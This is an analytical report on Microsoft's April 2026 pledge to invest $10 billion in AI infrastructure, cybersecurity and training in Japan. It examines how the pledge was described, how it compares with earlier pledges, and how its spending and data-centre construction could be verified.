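# Microsoft's April 2026 pledge to invest $10 billion in AI infrastructure in Japan

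## What Microsoft announced in Tokyo

On 3 April 2026, Microsoft announced that it would invest $10 billion (about 1.6 trillion yen) in Japan from 2026 through 2029. The plan covers data centres and other AI infrastructure, cooperation with Japanese authorities on cybersecurity, and AI training for engineers and industrial workers. Microsoft also wants to let its customers in Japan use computers owned by two Japanese companies, SoftBank Corp. and Sakura Internet. The pledge is Microsoft's largest in Japan and follows one of $2.9 billion in 2024.

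### The meeting with the prime minister

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, took the plan to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi at her office in Tokyo that Friday. The Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2026) recorded the visit as a courtesy call by Smith "and others". The others, shown in a photograph in Channels TV's *Microsoft To Invest $10bn For Japan AI Data Centres* (2026), were Junichi Miyakawa, head of SoftBank Corp.; Kunihiro Tanaka, head of Sakura Internet; Miki Tsusaka, president of Microsoft Japan; and Toshiro Ino, a vice minister at Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI).

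Reporters could attend the opening of the meeting. "We are making the biggest investment decision in Japan," Smith told Takaichi, according to a Kyodo News report carried by Bernama, *MICROSOFT TO MAKE US$10 BLN AI-RELATED INVESTMENT IN JAPAN* (2026). Takaichi called the plan "very meaningful" for data sovereignty, or control over data under one country's law and institutions. An official with access to the meeting also quoted her as welcoming "one of the largest-ever investments in Japan", according to Jiji Press' *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan*. In the written statement that Microsoft published, she said only that this was Microsoft's own largest investment in the country. That claim is safer, since Microsoft did not compare its investment with what other companies have spent there.

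Microsoft's main announcement came out the same day, as did a joint release in Japanese from Microsoft Japan and Sakura Internet describing their cooperation. Sakura, which is listed in Tokyo, also issued a short notice to investors because news outlets were already reporting on the talks. Its shares rose as much as 20.27 per cent that day, to 2,967 yen, according to Telecom Live's *Japan's Sakura Internet stock price jumps 20%* (2026).

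### Data centres, GPUs and the two Japanese companies

A cloud data centre is a building that houses servers and the storage, network links, power supply and cooling they need. Customers rent capacity there over a network instead of buying their own machines. Azure is Microsoft's cloud platform, where customers rent and manage computing, storage and AI services. It brought in more than $100 billion of Microsoft's total revenue of about $331 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, according to *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026).

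Training a large AI model means adjusting billions of numbers again and again, which takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Using the finished model to answer users' requests, called inference, takes the same kind of arithmetic. Most large AI models train and run on graphics processing units, or GPUs, because a GPU can do thousands of these calculations at once, many more than an ordinary processor can. A company that wants to build its own model therefore needs access to a great many GPUs, and few companies own enough.

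SoftBank Corp., one of Japan's largest telecoms operators, set out a plan in March 2026 to become a supplier of AI infrastructure, with a GPU cloud as one of the main components (SoftBank, 2026). In May it said it would launch a service in October that rents out GPUs for developing models, running them and processing data (SoftBank, 2026). SoftBank had already announced an alliance with Microsoft Japan on cloud services and AI in August 2023 (SoftBank, 2023).

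Sakura Internet is a much smaller company, founded in Osaka in 1996, that runs its own data centres in Japan. It has sold public cloud services since 2011, from sites in Tokyo and Ishikari, Hokkaido, according to Sakura Internet's *パブリッククラウドに関する当社の取り組み* (2026), a presentation to a government working group. In March 2026 it became the first Japanese company to get full approval for the Government Cloud, the set of cloud services that Japan's Digital Agency has cleared for national and local government systems. That approval, weeks before Microsoft's announcement, helps explain why a company of Sakura's size was at the meeting.

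### What Microsoft promised

Microsoft presented the plan as a response to Japan's needs, above all the government's economic security policy, which aims to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers for essential goods and services. Microsoft is itself a foreign supplier, and its answer to this tension was to cooperate with SoftBank and Sakura. It argued that some customers need GPUs managed by a Japanese operator and data that stays in Japan. Its examples were developers of Japanese large language models (AI that produces text) and companies working on physical AI, which controls machines such as robots and factory equipment.

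Microsoft also cited demand in Japan. By its own figures, nearly one in five working-age people there uses generative AI, compared with about one in six worldwide, and 94 per cent of the companies in the Nikkei 225 share index use its assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. The Copilot figure is weak evidence of how much computing Japan needs, because a company with a few dozen users counts the same as one with fifty thousand.

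Microsoft grouped its promises under the headings of technology, trust and talent. In the table, "firm" marks an outright promise with a figure, and "no number" marks an outright promise without one.

| Heading | Promise | Amount or number | Deadline | Partner | Status on 3 April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Invest in Japan | $10 billion | 2029 | – | Firm, with no breakdown |
| Technology | Expand Microsoft's own infrastructure in Japan | None | None of its own | – | No number |
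| Technology | Offer Japanese companies' GPUs through Azure | None | None | Sakura Internet, SoftBank Corp. | Under discussion with Sakura; SoftBank's terms unpublished |
| Trust | Share intelligence on cyber threats | None | None | National Cybersecurity Office | No number |
| Trust | Work jointly against cybercrime | None | None | National Police Agency | No number |
| Trust | Research grants | $1 million | None | Researchers in Japan | Firm |
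| Trust | Research fellowships | None | None | None named | No number |
| Talent | Train engineers and developers | 1 million people | 2030 | Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data, SoftBank | Firm |
| Talent | Open basic AI courses to union members | About 580,000 people | None | Japanese Electrical Electronic and Information Union | Firm on access, not on attendance |
| Talent | AI and cybersecurity training around Kyushu's chip industry | None | None | Kyushu Semiconductor Human Resource Development Consortium | No number |

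The research grants are the only item with a stated amount, $1 million, which is one ten-thousandth of the total. It is unknown how Microsoft plans to divide the rest. Its own infrastructure is very probably the most expensive item, because servers and buildings cost far more than courses or exchanges of information. But Microsoft mentioned this infrastructure only briefly, in the opening paragraph of the announcement, and gave no site, capacity or opening date. Under the technology heading, it described its Japanese partners and products it already sold.

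The pledge is also hard to judge because part of the package predates it. Microsoft had expanded Azure Local, a version of Azure that runs on a customer's own machines, in February. GitHub, its service for storing and sharing code, was already offering companies data residency in Japan, a guarantee that their code stays in the country. The union courses began as a pilot in October 2025, and Microsoft had worked with the Japanese police in 2025 to help dismantle scam networks in India. Extending these products and programs may be useful, but their existence at the end of 2029 would not be evidence that the April pledge had changed anything.

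The opening paragraph of Microsoft's announcement gives the training goal as "more than one million engineers, developers, and workers", but the detailed passage limits the million to engineers and developers and covers the union members separately. Microsoft promised to give the union's 580,000 members access to courses, which it could do even if none of them enrolled. In a later Japanese-language account of the programme, Microsoft said that it and the union aimed to teach the 580,000 members.

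### How the press described it

Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment "built around three pillars", with cybersecurity and training included in the total. Several news outlets described the $10 billion as money for data centres. eWeek's *Microsoft Unveils $10B Plan to Scale AI, Cloud, and Cybersecurity in Japan* (2026) opened with "a $10 billion investment that will fund new AI infrastructure". Channels TV reported that Microsoft would spend the money "to build artificial intelligence data centres and related infrastructure", although the same article later said that the investment included funds for cybersecurity and for training a million engineers. Kim's Reuters report, *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan for AI and cyber defence* (2026), was closer to Microsoft's wording and counted the training as part of the investment.

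Microsoft has not committed to spending any particular share of the $10 billion on buildings and servers, so dividing the total by the cost of a typical site does not give a reliable estimate of how many data centres Japan will get. Most of the money may well go into buildings and servers, but that is an inference from what they usually cost.

Reports differed on how far along the partnerships were. Jiji Press wrote that Microsoft "has teamed up" with SoftBank and Sakura to build a system for Azure users. Kyodo, in the Bernama report, reported Smith as saying that the company "will team up" with them, and Kim wrote that it "will work with" them. Telecom Live reported that Microsoft had "begun discussions" with both companies.

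The phrase "begun discussions" was accurate for Sakura. In a joint release attached to Sakura Internet's investor notice, *当社に関する一部報道について* (2026), the two companies announced that they had started to consider developing a joint service. Azure customers would keep using Microsoft's applications and management tools while the computing ran on Sakura's GPUs and the customers' AI models stayed in Japan. The release ended with a warning that the form of the service and its technical specifications could change. In the English version of the notice, *Regarding Certain Media Reports Concerning the Company* (2026), Sakura Internet stated more bluntly that "no specific matters have been determined at this time".

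Microsoft's main announcement also made the deal sound settled, which partly excuses the reporters who did so. Microsoft wrote that "domestic providers will offer GPU-based AI compute services through Azure", with no condition attached. The only sign of doubt was a quotation from Tanaka, Sakura's chief executive, who spoke of "ongoing discussions" and of "exploring the potential" to offer customers more options. Where the two documents differ, the Sakura notice deserves more weight. Sakura is a listed company, and it had strong reasons to be accurate when it told shareholders, on a day when its share price was jumping, that nothing had been decided.

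SoftBank's position is less clear. Miyakawa said that customers "will be able to" use SoftBank's computing platform from within Azure, which is firmer than anything Tanaka said. But Microsoft gave no start date, price or quantity of GPUs for SoftBank either, and Telecom Live reported that SoftBank was part of the same discussions as Sakura. All of this would be consistent with an agreement in principle whose terms are still to be worked out.

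Some reports also blurred who would build what. MLex's news summary, *Microsoft to invest $10 billion in Japan for AI infrastructure* (2026), said Microsoft planned to collaborate with SoftBank and Sakura to "establish domestic data centers". Microsoft's announcement describes an expansion of its own infrastructure and, separately, GPU services that SoftBank and Sakura would supply. It does not mention joint data centres. Jiji Press kept the two plans separate. Progress on one, such as Sakura installing more GPUs in Ishikari, would therefore not show progress on the other.

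Miyakawa, who attended the meeting and appears in Microsoft's announcement, runs SoftBank Corp., the telecoms operator. Bernama and Channels TV both named the partner as its parent, the investment company SoftBank Group. SoftBank Group makes very large AI investments of its own around the world, and its accounts are the wrong place to look for progress on the Japanese plan.

Microsoft has described the pledge inconsistently. In a headline on its data-centre website, it put the investment at 1.6 trillion yen and wrote "national security" where its English announcement has "cybersecurity". This is most likely a loose translation, since the listed measures concern cyberattacks and online crime and none involves the armed forces. Microsoft has also given different periods for the $10 billion. In its later account of the union courses, it gave the period as the next three years, which from April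 2026 would end in spring 2029. In the April announcement, the period is "from 2026 through 2029", which Kyodo took to mean four years. The April announcement is the better guide because it is the formal one, and it gives Microsoft until the end of December 2029.

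## What the $10 billion covers and how to compare it

Microsoft has not broken down the $10 billion, apart from $1 million for research grants, and its April announcement did not define "investment". Companies use that word for several kinds of spending. In at least one other country, only about half of what Microsoft called investment was for data centres and equipment.

### What can count as an investment

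The narrowest common meaning of "investment" is capital expenditure, or spending on assets that will be used for more than a year. For a data centre, this includes land, a building, a grid connection, generators and cooling, and much of that money goes to local landowners, utilities and builders. The servers in an AI data centre usually cost more than all of these combined. Microsoft (2026) told investors on its July 2026 earnings call that about two thirds of its worldwide capital expenditure between April and June was for short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. The share was about three quarters between July and September, the Chinese business outlet Yicai reported.

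If Microsoft spent all $10 billion on assets in those proportions, between $6.7 billion and $7.5 billion would go on short-lived equipment. Japan would probably import most of it, because factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the leading AI chips. The equipment would still be in Japan and serve customers there, so it is fair to call it an investment in the country, but Japanese companies would receive less than half of the money.

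Spending on servers is also a poor measure of growth, because some new machines only replace old ones. On Microsoft's April 2026 earnings call, finance chief Amy Hood listed replacing worn-out servers among the priorities competing for new equipment (Microsoft, 2026). The full price of a replacement counts as capital expenditure, even if the number of servers stays the same. Prices have risen too. At the time, Hood expected Microsoft to spend roughly $190 billion in 2026, and she attributed about $25 billion of that, or 13 per cent, to higher component prices. Microsoft could therefore reach a dollar target partly by paying more for the same machines.

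Leases complicate the count further. A finance lease is close to buying a building on credit, so Microsoft adds its full value to capital expenditure when the lease starts. An operating lease is closer to ordinary rent, so Microsoft leaves it out. For example, under a 15-year lease at $100 million a year starting in January 2028, Microsoft would have paid $200 million in rent by the end of 2029. If this were a finance lease, it would add about $1 billion to capital expenditure on the first day, assuming an interest rate of 5 per cent. Microsoft has not disclosed which of these amounts, if either, it would count towards the Japanese pledge.

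The choice can change reported capital expenditure by billions of dollars. Accountants decide between the two treatments partly by how much of a building's useful life the lease covers, and 75 per cent is a common threshold. From July 2026 Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A 15-year lease on a new building used to cover its whole assumed life. It now covers 60 per cent, which is below the threshold, so it can be an operating lease. Microsoft therefore lowered its forecast of capital expenditure for 2026 from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, a reduction one and a half times the size of the Japanese pledge, although Hood said that its expectations were otherwise unchanged.

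A broader definition of investment, which Microsoft has used before, includes operating costs such as electricity, maintenance, network fees and salaries. In September 2025 Microsoft pledged $30 billion for the United Kingdom from 2025 through 2028, about half for capital expenditure and the rest for its operations there. For the United Arab Emirates, Brad Smith wrote that Microsoft planned to spend $7.9 billion from 2026 through 2029, with about $5.5 billion going to capital expenditure and $2.4 billion to local operating costs. Capital expenditure would make up about $5 billion of the Japanese pledge if it were divided like the British one, or about $7 billion if it were divided like the Emirati one.

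Deccan Herald's *Microsoft to invest USD 10 billion in Japan* reported that the total also includes training. Microsoft could value that training at what it pays teachers, or at the price it would normally charge for courses and software. The money runs through 2029, while the training deadline is 2030. Training is unlikely to take a large share, since even at $500 a person, training a million people would cost $500 million, or 5 per cent of the pledge.

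### The yearly rate and the exchange rate

Ten billion dollars over the four calendar years from 2026 through 2029 averages $2.5 billion a year. Microsoft's previous pledge, in April 2024, was $2.9 billion "over the next two years" (Microsoft, 2024), or $1.45 billion a year. The new total is 3.4 times as large, but it covers twice as many years, so the yearly rate is only about 1.7 times as large.

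Microsoft's *日本の電機産業でAIリスキリングを主導する労働組合*, its account of the union courses, gives a shorter period of three years. Over that period, $10 billion would come to a higher rate of $3.3 billion a year, or 2.3 times the 2024 rate.

A bigger problem is that the two pledges cover different things, so "more than triple" is accurate only for the headline totals. In 2024 Microsoft promised the $2.9 billion for cloud and AI infrastructure and described training, research and cybersecurity alongside it. In 2026 it put all of these under one total. Four years of infrastructure spending at the 2024 rate would come to $5.8 billion, so Microsoft could spend $4.2 billion of the new pledge on other things and still build no faster than it promised in 2024. With the British mix of capital and operating costs, it would build more slowly, at $1.25 billion a year. Nobody outside the company can rule that out, though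 the large share of equipment in Microsoft's spending makes a faster rate more likely.

Microsoft stated the pledge as both $10 billion and 1.6 trillion yen, which implies an exchange rate of 160 yen to the dollar. Its April announcement marked the yen amount as approximate, so the dollar amount is probably the one it means to honour. If so, each one-yen change in the exchange rate changes the value of the pledge by 10 billion yen. At 140 yen to the dollar, $10 billion is worth 1.4 trillion yen, and at 180 it is worth 1.8 trillion. If Microsoft instead treated 1.6 trillion yen as the promise, it would need $11.4 billion at 140 and $8.9 billion at 180.

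These exchange-rate swings affect some purchases more than others. Japanese builders quote in yen, so a stronger yen makes construction more expensive for a company with a dollar budget. GPUs are priced in dollars, so Microsoft could still buy about as many. A report in 2029 that Microsoft had spent 1.4 trillion yen would not be evidence of a shortfall without the exchange rates at which it spent the money.

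### What became of the 2024 pledge

The 2024 pledge is the natural test case because its two years ended in April 2026, within days of Smith's visit to Takaichi. Microsoft made it on 9 April 2024, when Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, was visiting Washington. *Courtesy call on Prime Minister KISHIDA by Microsoft Vice Chair and President* (2024), from the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, gives the same purpose for the $2.9 billion, to expand Microsoft's cloud and AI infrastructure in Japan. Microsoft said the sum effectively doubled its existing infrastructure commitment there. That implies an earlier commitment of roughly the same size, but Microsoft gave no dates for it.

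Besides training, some of Microsoft's other 2024 promises have visible results. Microsoft opened its research laboratory in Tokyo in November 2024. It had also promised $10 million in research grants over five years to the University of Tokyo and to a partnership between Keio University and Carnegie Mellon University. In a statement for the 2026 announcement, Keio's president mentioned research at a Keio AI centre since 2024, which is consistent with that promise but doesn't show how much Microsoft has paid. The five years run until 2029, so any remaining grants could fall within the period of the new pledge.

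There is very little public evidence of how much of the $2.9 billion Microsoft has spent. In its 2026 announcement, Microsoft referred to "the $2.9 billion investment Microsoft made in Japan in April 2024". The past tense suggests that the investment is complete, but April 2024 is when Microsoft promised the money, which was to be spent over two years. The announcement does not include the amount spent, a list of sites or a figure for added capacity. The only result of the 2024 package that Microsoft quantified was the number of people trained. Neither Microsoft nor anyone else is known to have published an audit of the spending.

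Microsoft could still have spent the money. Its worldwide spending has grown so fast that $1.45 billion a year in one of the world's largest economies is quite believable. But Microsoft had an obvious occasion to report the result and a reason to want credit for it, and it reported a training figure instead. It may not give a detailed account of the $10 billion in early 2030 either.

Microsoft has also broadened its description of the 2024 money since pledging it. In its account of the union courses, Microsoft wrote that it had trained 3.4 million people "through its earlier $2.9 billion investment". In 2024 it had promised that sum for infrastructure and announced the training separately. The change may just be loose writing by a different department. It would still matter in an audit, because a company that later counts training toward an infrastructure budget can report the budget as spent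 after building less infrastructure. The 2026 pledge would make this even easier, because it never had a separate infrastructure budget.

It is only partly clear whether the $10 billion includes older plans. Microsoft called it "additional" in the account of the union courses and wrote in the April announcement that the new commitments "build on" the $2.9 billion. Both phrases suggest that Microsoft is not simply counting the 2024 money again, but the total could still include projects it had planned before April 2026 and never announced. Data centres take years to plan and build, so at least some of the sites due to open by 2029 were probably in the company's plans before Smith went to Tokyo.

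The two pledges also overlap slightly, because the 2024 pledge ran into April 2026 and the new one covers 2026 from January. If Microsoft spent the 2024 money at an even pace, it would have spent about $400 million of it between 1 January and 9 April 2026. It could count that sum towards both pledges unless it keeps separate accounts.

### Japan's share of Microsoft's spending

Microsoft spent more than $145 billion on capital expenditure in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. The Japanese pledge averages $2.5 billion a year, or about 1.7 per cent of that. Spending has since risen to $45.2 billion for July to September 2026, with about $170 billion forecast for the calendar year, according to Herrera (2026) in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*. At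 the July to September rate, Microsoft spends $10 billion worldwide in about 20 days.

Microsoft can easily afford the pledge, so late deliveries are a more likely reason for failure than a shortage of money. Hood said that the July-to-September figure, which was below analysts' predictions, reflected delays in capacity that Microsoft had expected from other companies. She also said that demand still exceeded supply. When equipment is scarce, a server that goes to Japan is one that Microsoft cannot install in Virginia or Sydney, and the company has made no public promise about what priority Japan will get.

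The pledge looks less like a shift towards Japan when compared with the growth in Microsoft's worldwide spending. Cash payments for property and equipment are the better measure here, as they exclude finance leases and are available for both periods. These payments came to $44.5 billion in the fiscal year to June 2024 and $115.9 billion in the year to June 2026, according to *Microsoft FY2026 earnings analysis* (2026). The 2024 pledge, at $1.45 billion a year, equalled 3.3 per cent of the payments in the year Microsoft announced it, while the yearly rate of the 2026 pledge equals 2.2 per cent. Between those two years, worldwide payments grew by a factor of 2.6 and the yearly rate pledged to Japan by a factor of 1.7.

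These percentages are rough, because some of the pledged money may not be capital expenditure and Microsoft did not say that either pledge would be all it spent in Japan. Still, they suggest that Japan has not moved up Microsoft's list of priorities. The new pledge may be the company's largest in the country mainly because its total capital expenditure has grown.

### Other pledges in Japan and elsewhere in Asia

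Amazon has pledged more to Japan than Microsoft has. In January 2024 its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, announced that it would invest 2.26 trillion yen there by 2027, on top of what it had spent through 2022. That is 452 billion yen a year from 2023 through 2027, compared with 400 billion for Microsoft. Oracle (2024) announced in April 2024 that it would invest more than $8 billion over ten years. Its total is four fifths of Microsoft's, but its yearly rate is less than a third. Google announced in October 2022 that it would invest 100 billion yen in Japan through 2024, in a programme that had begun in 2021.

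Microsoft has pledged more to India than to Japan. In December 2025 it pledged $17.5 billion, which it called its largest investment in Asia, over the same four calendar years, 2026 through 2029. In the spring of 2024 it had pledged $2.2 billion to Malaysia and $1.7 billion to Indonesia, each over four years.

The table puts these pledges on a yearly basis, with yen amounts converted at 160 to the dollar.

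| Pledge | Period | Total | Average per year | Overlap with 2026–2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft in Japan (2026) | 2026–2029 | $10 billion | $2.5 billion | – |
| Microsoft in Japan (2024) | April 2024 – April 2026 | $2.9 billion | $1.45 billion | January to April 2026 |
| Amazon in Japan | 2023–2027 | $14.1 billion | $2.8 billion | 2026 and 2027 |
| Oracle in Japan | April 2024 – April 2034 | More than $8 billion | More than $0.8 billion | All four years |
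| Google in Japan | 2021–2024 | $0.6 billion | $0.16 billion | None |
| Microsoft in India | 2026–2029 | $17.5 billion | $4.4 billion | All four years |
| Microsoft in Malaysia | 2024–2028 | $2.2 billion | $0.55 billion | 2026 to spring 2028 |
| Microsoft in Indonesia | 2024–2028 | $1.7 billion | $0.43 billion | 2026 to spring 2028 |

The dollar figures in Amazon's row depend on the exchange rate. When Amazon made its pledge, a dollar bought about 148 yen, so the total was worth a little over $15 billion, or $3 billion a year. At Microsoft's rate of 160 yen, the same pledge is worth $2.8 billion a year, which reduces Amazon's lead over Microsoft from about 22 per cent to 13 per cent.

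The totals are promises, and the companies may define investment differently, so a gap of 13 per cent is too small to support a ranking. Larger gaps are safer to interpret. Microsoft is promising Japan about three times as much a year as Oracle is, and India about 1.75 times as much as Japan. Google's pledge ended before Microsoft's new one began, so it is weak evidence of Google's plans for the late 2020s. Annual averages also don't show when the money will be spent, and Microsoft could spend most of it in 2028 and 2029 and still keep its promise.

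### Documents that could confirm the spending

The categories in Microsoft's audited annual accounts are too broad to show its spending in Japan. The report for the year to June 2026 divides $475.5 billion of long-lived assets between the United States ($300.4 billion) and "other countries" ($175.2 billion). Microsoft lists a country separately only if that country has more than 10 per cent of the total, now about $47.6 billion. Even if the entire pledge were spent on long-lived assets that never lost value, it would account for only 2.1 per cent of the total.

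Even if Microsoft reported a separate figure for Japan, it might be misleading, because Microsoft sorts assets by the location of the company that controls them. If an American subsidiary controlled a data centre near Tokyo, the centre's value would appear under the United States.

Microsoft's accounts also list money it has committed but not yet paid. At the end of June 2026 this included $34.6 billion for construction and $194.1 billion for purchases, mainly for data centres. These contracts would be stronger evidence than a press release, but Microsoft does not list them by country. BTW Media's *Microsoft $329.1bn uncommenced datacentre leases* put the leases that had not yet begun at $329.1 billion, most of them for data centres, and noted that the company had also not disclosed their locations or landlords.

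Microsoft also files reports in Japan. In March 2026 the American parent company submitted a half-year report to the Kanto Local Finance Bureau, a regional office of Japan's finance ministry. The report was for the whole group, not the Japanese subsidiary on its own, and covered July to December 2025, before the new pledge began.

The accounts of Microsoft's Japanese companies would be a more direct source on its spending there. Japanese law requires an ordinary joint-stock company to publish a balance sheet, and a large one to publish an income statement as well. A jump of several hundred billion yen in fixed assets would be good evidence of construction. But the law does not require a *godo kaisha*, a type of limited liability company popular with foreign investors, to publish accounts. Servers in Japan may also belong to a group company abroad, and would then not appear on the local balance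 sheet.

Public land and building records are useful because they do not depend on Microsoft's description of its spending, but each covers only part of the money.

| Record | What an outsider could confirm | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's annual report | Worldwide spending, leases and purchase commitments | A figure for Japan |
| Accounts of Microsoft's Japanese companies | Growth in the assets they own | Assets of other group companies, and any split by project |
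| Land register | The owner of a site and the date of purchase | Usually the price, and often the tenant of a leased building |
| Building plans filed with local authorities | The client, the purpose and the floor area | The equipment inside and its final cost |
| Customs statistics | Total imports of servers into Japan | The names of the importers |

A researcher could estimate the minimum Microsoft had spent on its own sites by combining land and building records with typical construction costs. The estimate would be least reliable for servers, which are probably the largest item. Japanese municipalities tax servers as business assets, but they keep individual companies' returns confidential.

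Microsoft could fill most of these gaps with a one-page breakdown of its spending. Smith published a breakdown for the Emirates that gave the amount spent since 2023 and the amount still to come, each divided into capital expenditure and local operating costs. Microsoft had published no such breakdown for Japan by early December 2026.

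## Checking whether the data centres get built

Data centre construction is easier to observe than spending, because a large data centre needs land, a power supply and a year or more of building work. But by early December 2026, Microsoft had not named any new site in Japan under the April pledge, and no land purchase, lease or opening tied to it had become public.

### Microsoft's data centres in Japan

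Microsoft organises Azure into regions, which are groups of data centres close enough together for customers to use them almost as one. Japan has had two since February 2014, when Microsoft's *New Azure datacenters available in Japan* (2014) announced Japan East in Saitama Prefecture and Japan West in Osaka Prefecture. Microsoft's *Azure regions list* now gives the location of Japan East as "Tokyo, Saitama". Both regions have availability zones, separate groups of data centres with their own power, cooling and network, so a failure in one need not stop the others. Microsoft says Japan West got its zones in April 2025.

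The list includes no third Japanese region. That alone proves little, because the June 2026 version also left out Hyderabad in India, where Microsoft opened a region three months later. But Microsoft had said well in advance that a new Indian region would open in 2026, and it has said nothing similar about Japan.

Shulman Advisory's *Japan Data Center Update 14* (2026) reported that Microsoft would add chips and other AI equipment at its facilities in eastern and western Japan. This is the best clue to where the money will go, and it seems to mean growth within the two existing regions. If so, a good part of the money could go into existing buildings, where outsiders would see little of it. Some of the money pledged in 2024 was used this way. In March 2025, Microsoft's *Accelerating Japan's growth with AI* announced that Nvidia GPUs would be available in Japan from mid-April, a year after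 the pledge, but did not give the quantity or name a building.

Microsoft is more open in other countries. In June 2026 it named the Norwegian municipality of Sandnes as the site of a new data centre, and a spokesperson gave the capacity as 25 megawatts (Sævold, 2026, *Microsoft skal bygge datasenter i Sandnes*). In November it described a planned cloud region in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, that would become its largest in Southeast Asia, according to Rojas (2026) in *Microsoft plans second Malaysia cloud region in Johor Bahru*. The cloud region it opened in Hyderabad in September was part of a $20.5 billion commitment to India, according to Prokerala's *Microsoft launches 4th cloud region in India, bets big on AI*.

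Microsoft's *2025 Fact sheets* (2025) lists documents on its data centres in Taiwan, Korea, Malaysia and several other places, but none for Japan. Microsoft's *Japan*, a web page for communities near its data centres, makes general environmental and social pledges but gives no addresses. Cloud companies often keep addresses quiet for security, and a buyer still negotiating for land has a good commercial reason to say nothing. Neither reason would stop Microsoft from publishing each region's total capacity in megawatts.

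### How much capacity $10 billion could buy

Microsoft has not given a capacity target, so capacity has to be estimated from cost. The industry measures data centre capacity in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, and 1,000 MW is one gigawatt.

Microsoft's own results give a low cost of about $32 million per MW. The company told investors in April that it had added "another gigawatt of capacity" worldwide between January and March 2026, and its capital expenditure in those months was $31.9 billion. The ratio is crude because part of the money went on sites that will open later. Some of the new gigawatt is also probably in rented buildings whose operating leases aren't counted as capital expenditure, which would make capacity look cheaper than it is.

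Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, gave a higher figure in August 2025, telling investors that a one-gigawatt AI data centre cost $50 billion to $60 billion with its servers, or $50 million to $60 million per MW. His figure was for a site full of the newest GPUs. Azure also needs ordinary servers, which cost less per MW, but component prices have risen since he spoke.

| Assumption | Money for buildings and equipment | Cost per MW | Capacity |
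|---|---|---|---|
| All of the pledge, at Microsoft's worldwide ratio | $10 billion | $32 million | About 310 MW |
| All of the pledge, at Huang's lower figure | $10 billion | $50 million | 200 MW |
| All of the pledge, at Huang's higher figure | $10 billion | $60 million | About 170 MW |
| Half of the pledge, as in Britain, at Huang's higher figure | $5 billion | $60 million | About 80 MW |

The pledge will most likely add between 100 and 200 MW of data centre capacity. The top of the range is less likely because Microsoft has counted operating costs in similar pledges and will probably buy many GPUs for an AI plan. Any servers that only replace old ones would reduce the net gain.

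Sakura Internet told a Japanese government panel in January 2026 that one of Nvidia's current AI servers, which holds eight GPUs, draws about 14 kilowatts, compared with 2 for an ordinary server. A 150 MW site that used a fifth of its power for cooling and other overheads could run about 8,500 of these AI servers, or nearly 70,000 GPUs. That would be a large installation for Japan, where Sakura's whole Ishikari site can take 30 MW. The joint venture of Digital Realty, an American data-centre landlord, and Mitsubishi Corporation has about 170 MW for servers across eight sites in Japan, according to EconoTimes' *Digital Realty's Osaka Data Center Is Scheduled to Open in 2028* (2026).

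The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that Japan's data centres would use about 15 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, a rise of 80 per cent. That implies they used about 19 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average draw of 2.1 gigawatts. Another 100 to 200 MW running constantly at full power would add 5 to 9 per cent to that draw. The true percentage would be smaller, because data centres rarely run at full power and Japan has built more of them since 2024. At the rate it reported for early 2026, Microsoft adds 100 to 200 MW of capacity worldwide every nine to eighteen days.

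### From a site to a working server

Building new capacity on an empty site involves the steps below, some of which overlap. The times are typical for a large project, but a single project can be much faster or slower.

| Step | Usual time in Japan | Public sign |
|---|---|---|
| Find and buy a site | Several months to more than a year | Change of owner in the land register, or an announcement by the seller |
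| Get a grid connection | From about two years to ten in the most crowded areas | Work on a substation or power line, usually without the customer's name |
| Get permits | A few months, and longer where neighbours object | A notice board at the site with the client, use and height of the building |
| Build, or lease a finished building | 18 months to three years to build; months to lease | Construction, or a landlord's announcement, often without the tenant's name |
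| Install servers | Weeks to months after delivery | Almost none |
| Open to customers | Immediate | New regions, zones or types of GPU on Azure's public lists |

A company that finds land with power available can move fairly fast. NTT Data, a Japanese technology company, announced in May 2025 that it had bought land for data centres with a capacity of about 100 MW in Tochigi Prefecture and 36 MW in Osaka. It planned to open the first building in the fiscal year starting in April 2027, roughly two to three years after the purchase, according to w.media's *NTT Data acquires land for DC development in Japan* (2025). Microsoft finished its Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin a little over two years after first announcing it, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026).

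The pledge runs until the end of 2029, three years and nine months after its announcement. On NTT Data's schedule, a building due to open by then needs land sometime between early 2027 and early 2028. If no purchase, building notice or large lease has become public by that point, new Microsoft buildings are unlikely to add much capacity within the pledge period. Outsiders could still miss a lease, because landlords tend to describe such tenants only as "a hyperscaler".

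Equipment for existing buildings would arrive sooner, but the electricity supply limits how much they can run. By Sakura's figures, a hall with 2 MW for servers can run 1,000 ordinary machines or about 140 AI servers, so filling an old data centre with GPUs often means asking for a bigger grid connection. Azure's list of machine types would show when a new GPU became available in Japan East, but not how many had been installed.

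Microsoft promised to invest the $10 billion by the end of 2029, but not to open anything by then. Unfinished buildings and uninstalled servers could both count towards the total, so for readers interested in computing in Japan, the last row of the table matters more than the spending.

### Power, labour and chips

Electricity is the hardest constraint. A developer applies to the regional grid company, which studies whether its lines and substations can carry the extra load. If they can't, the grid company has to build more, and the developer usually pays part of the cost and waits. Developers around Tokyo commonly cite waits of five to ten years for a large new connection in the most crowded areas. Osaka has shortages too, and the prefecture has set up a council of officials and companies to deal with power capacity and the supply of sites, according to the law firm Freshfields. After twelve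 years in both regions, Microsoft may hold power contracts that it has not fully used, which would let it avoid much of the wait, but it has not disclosed any.

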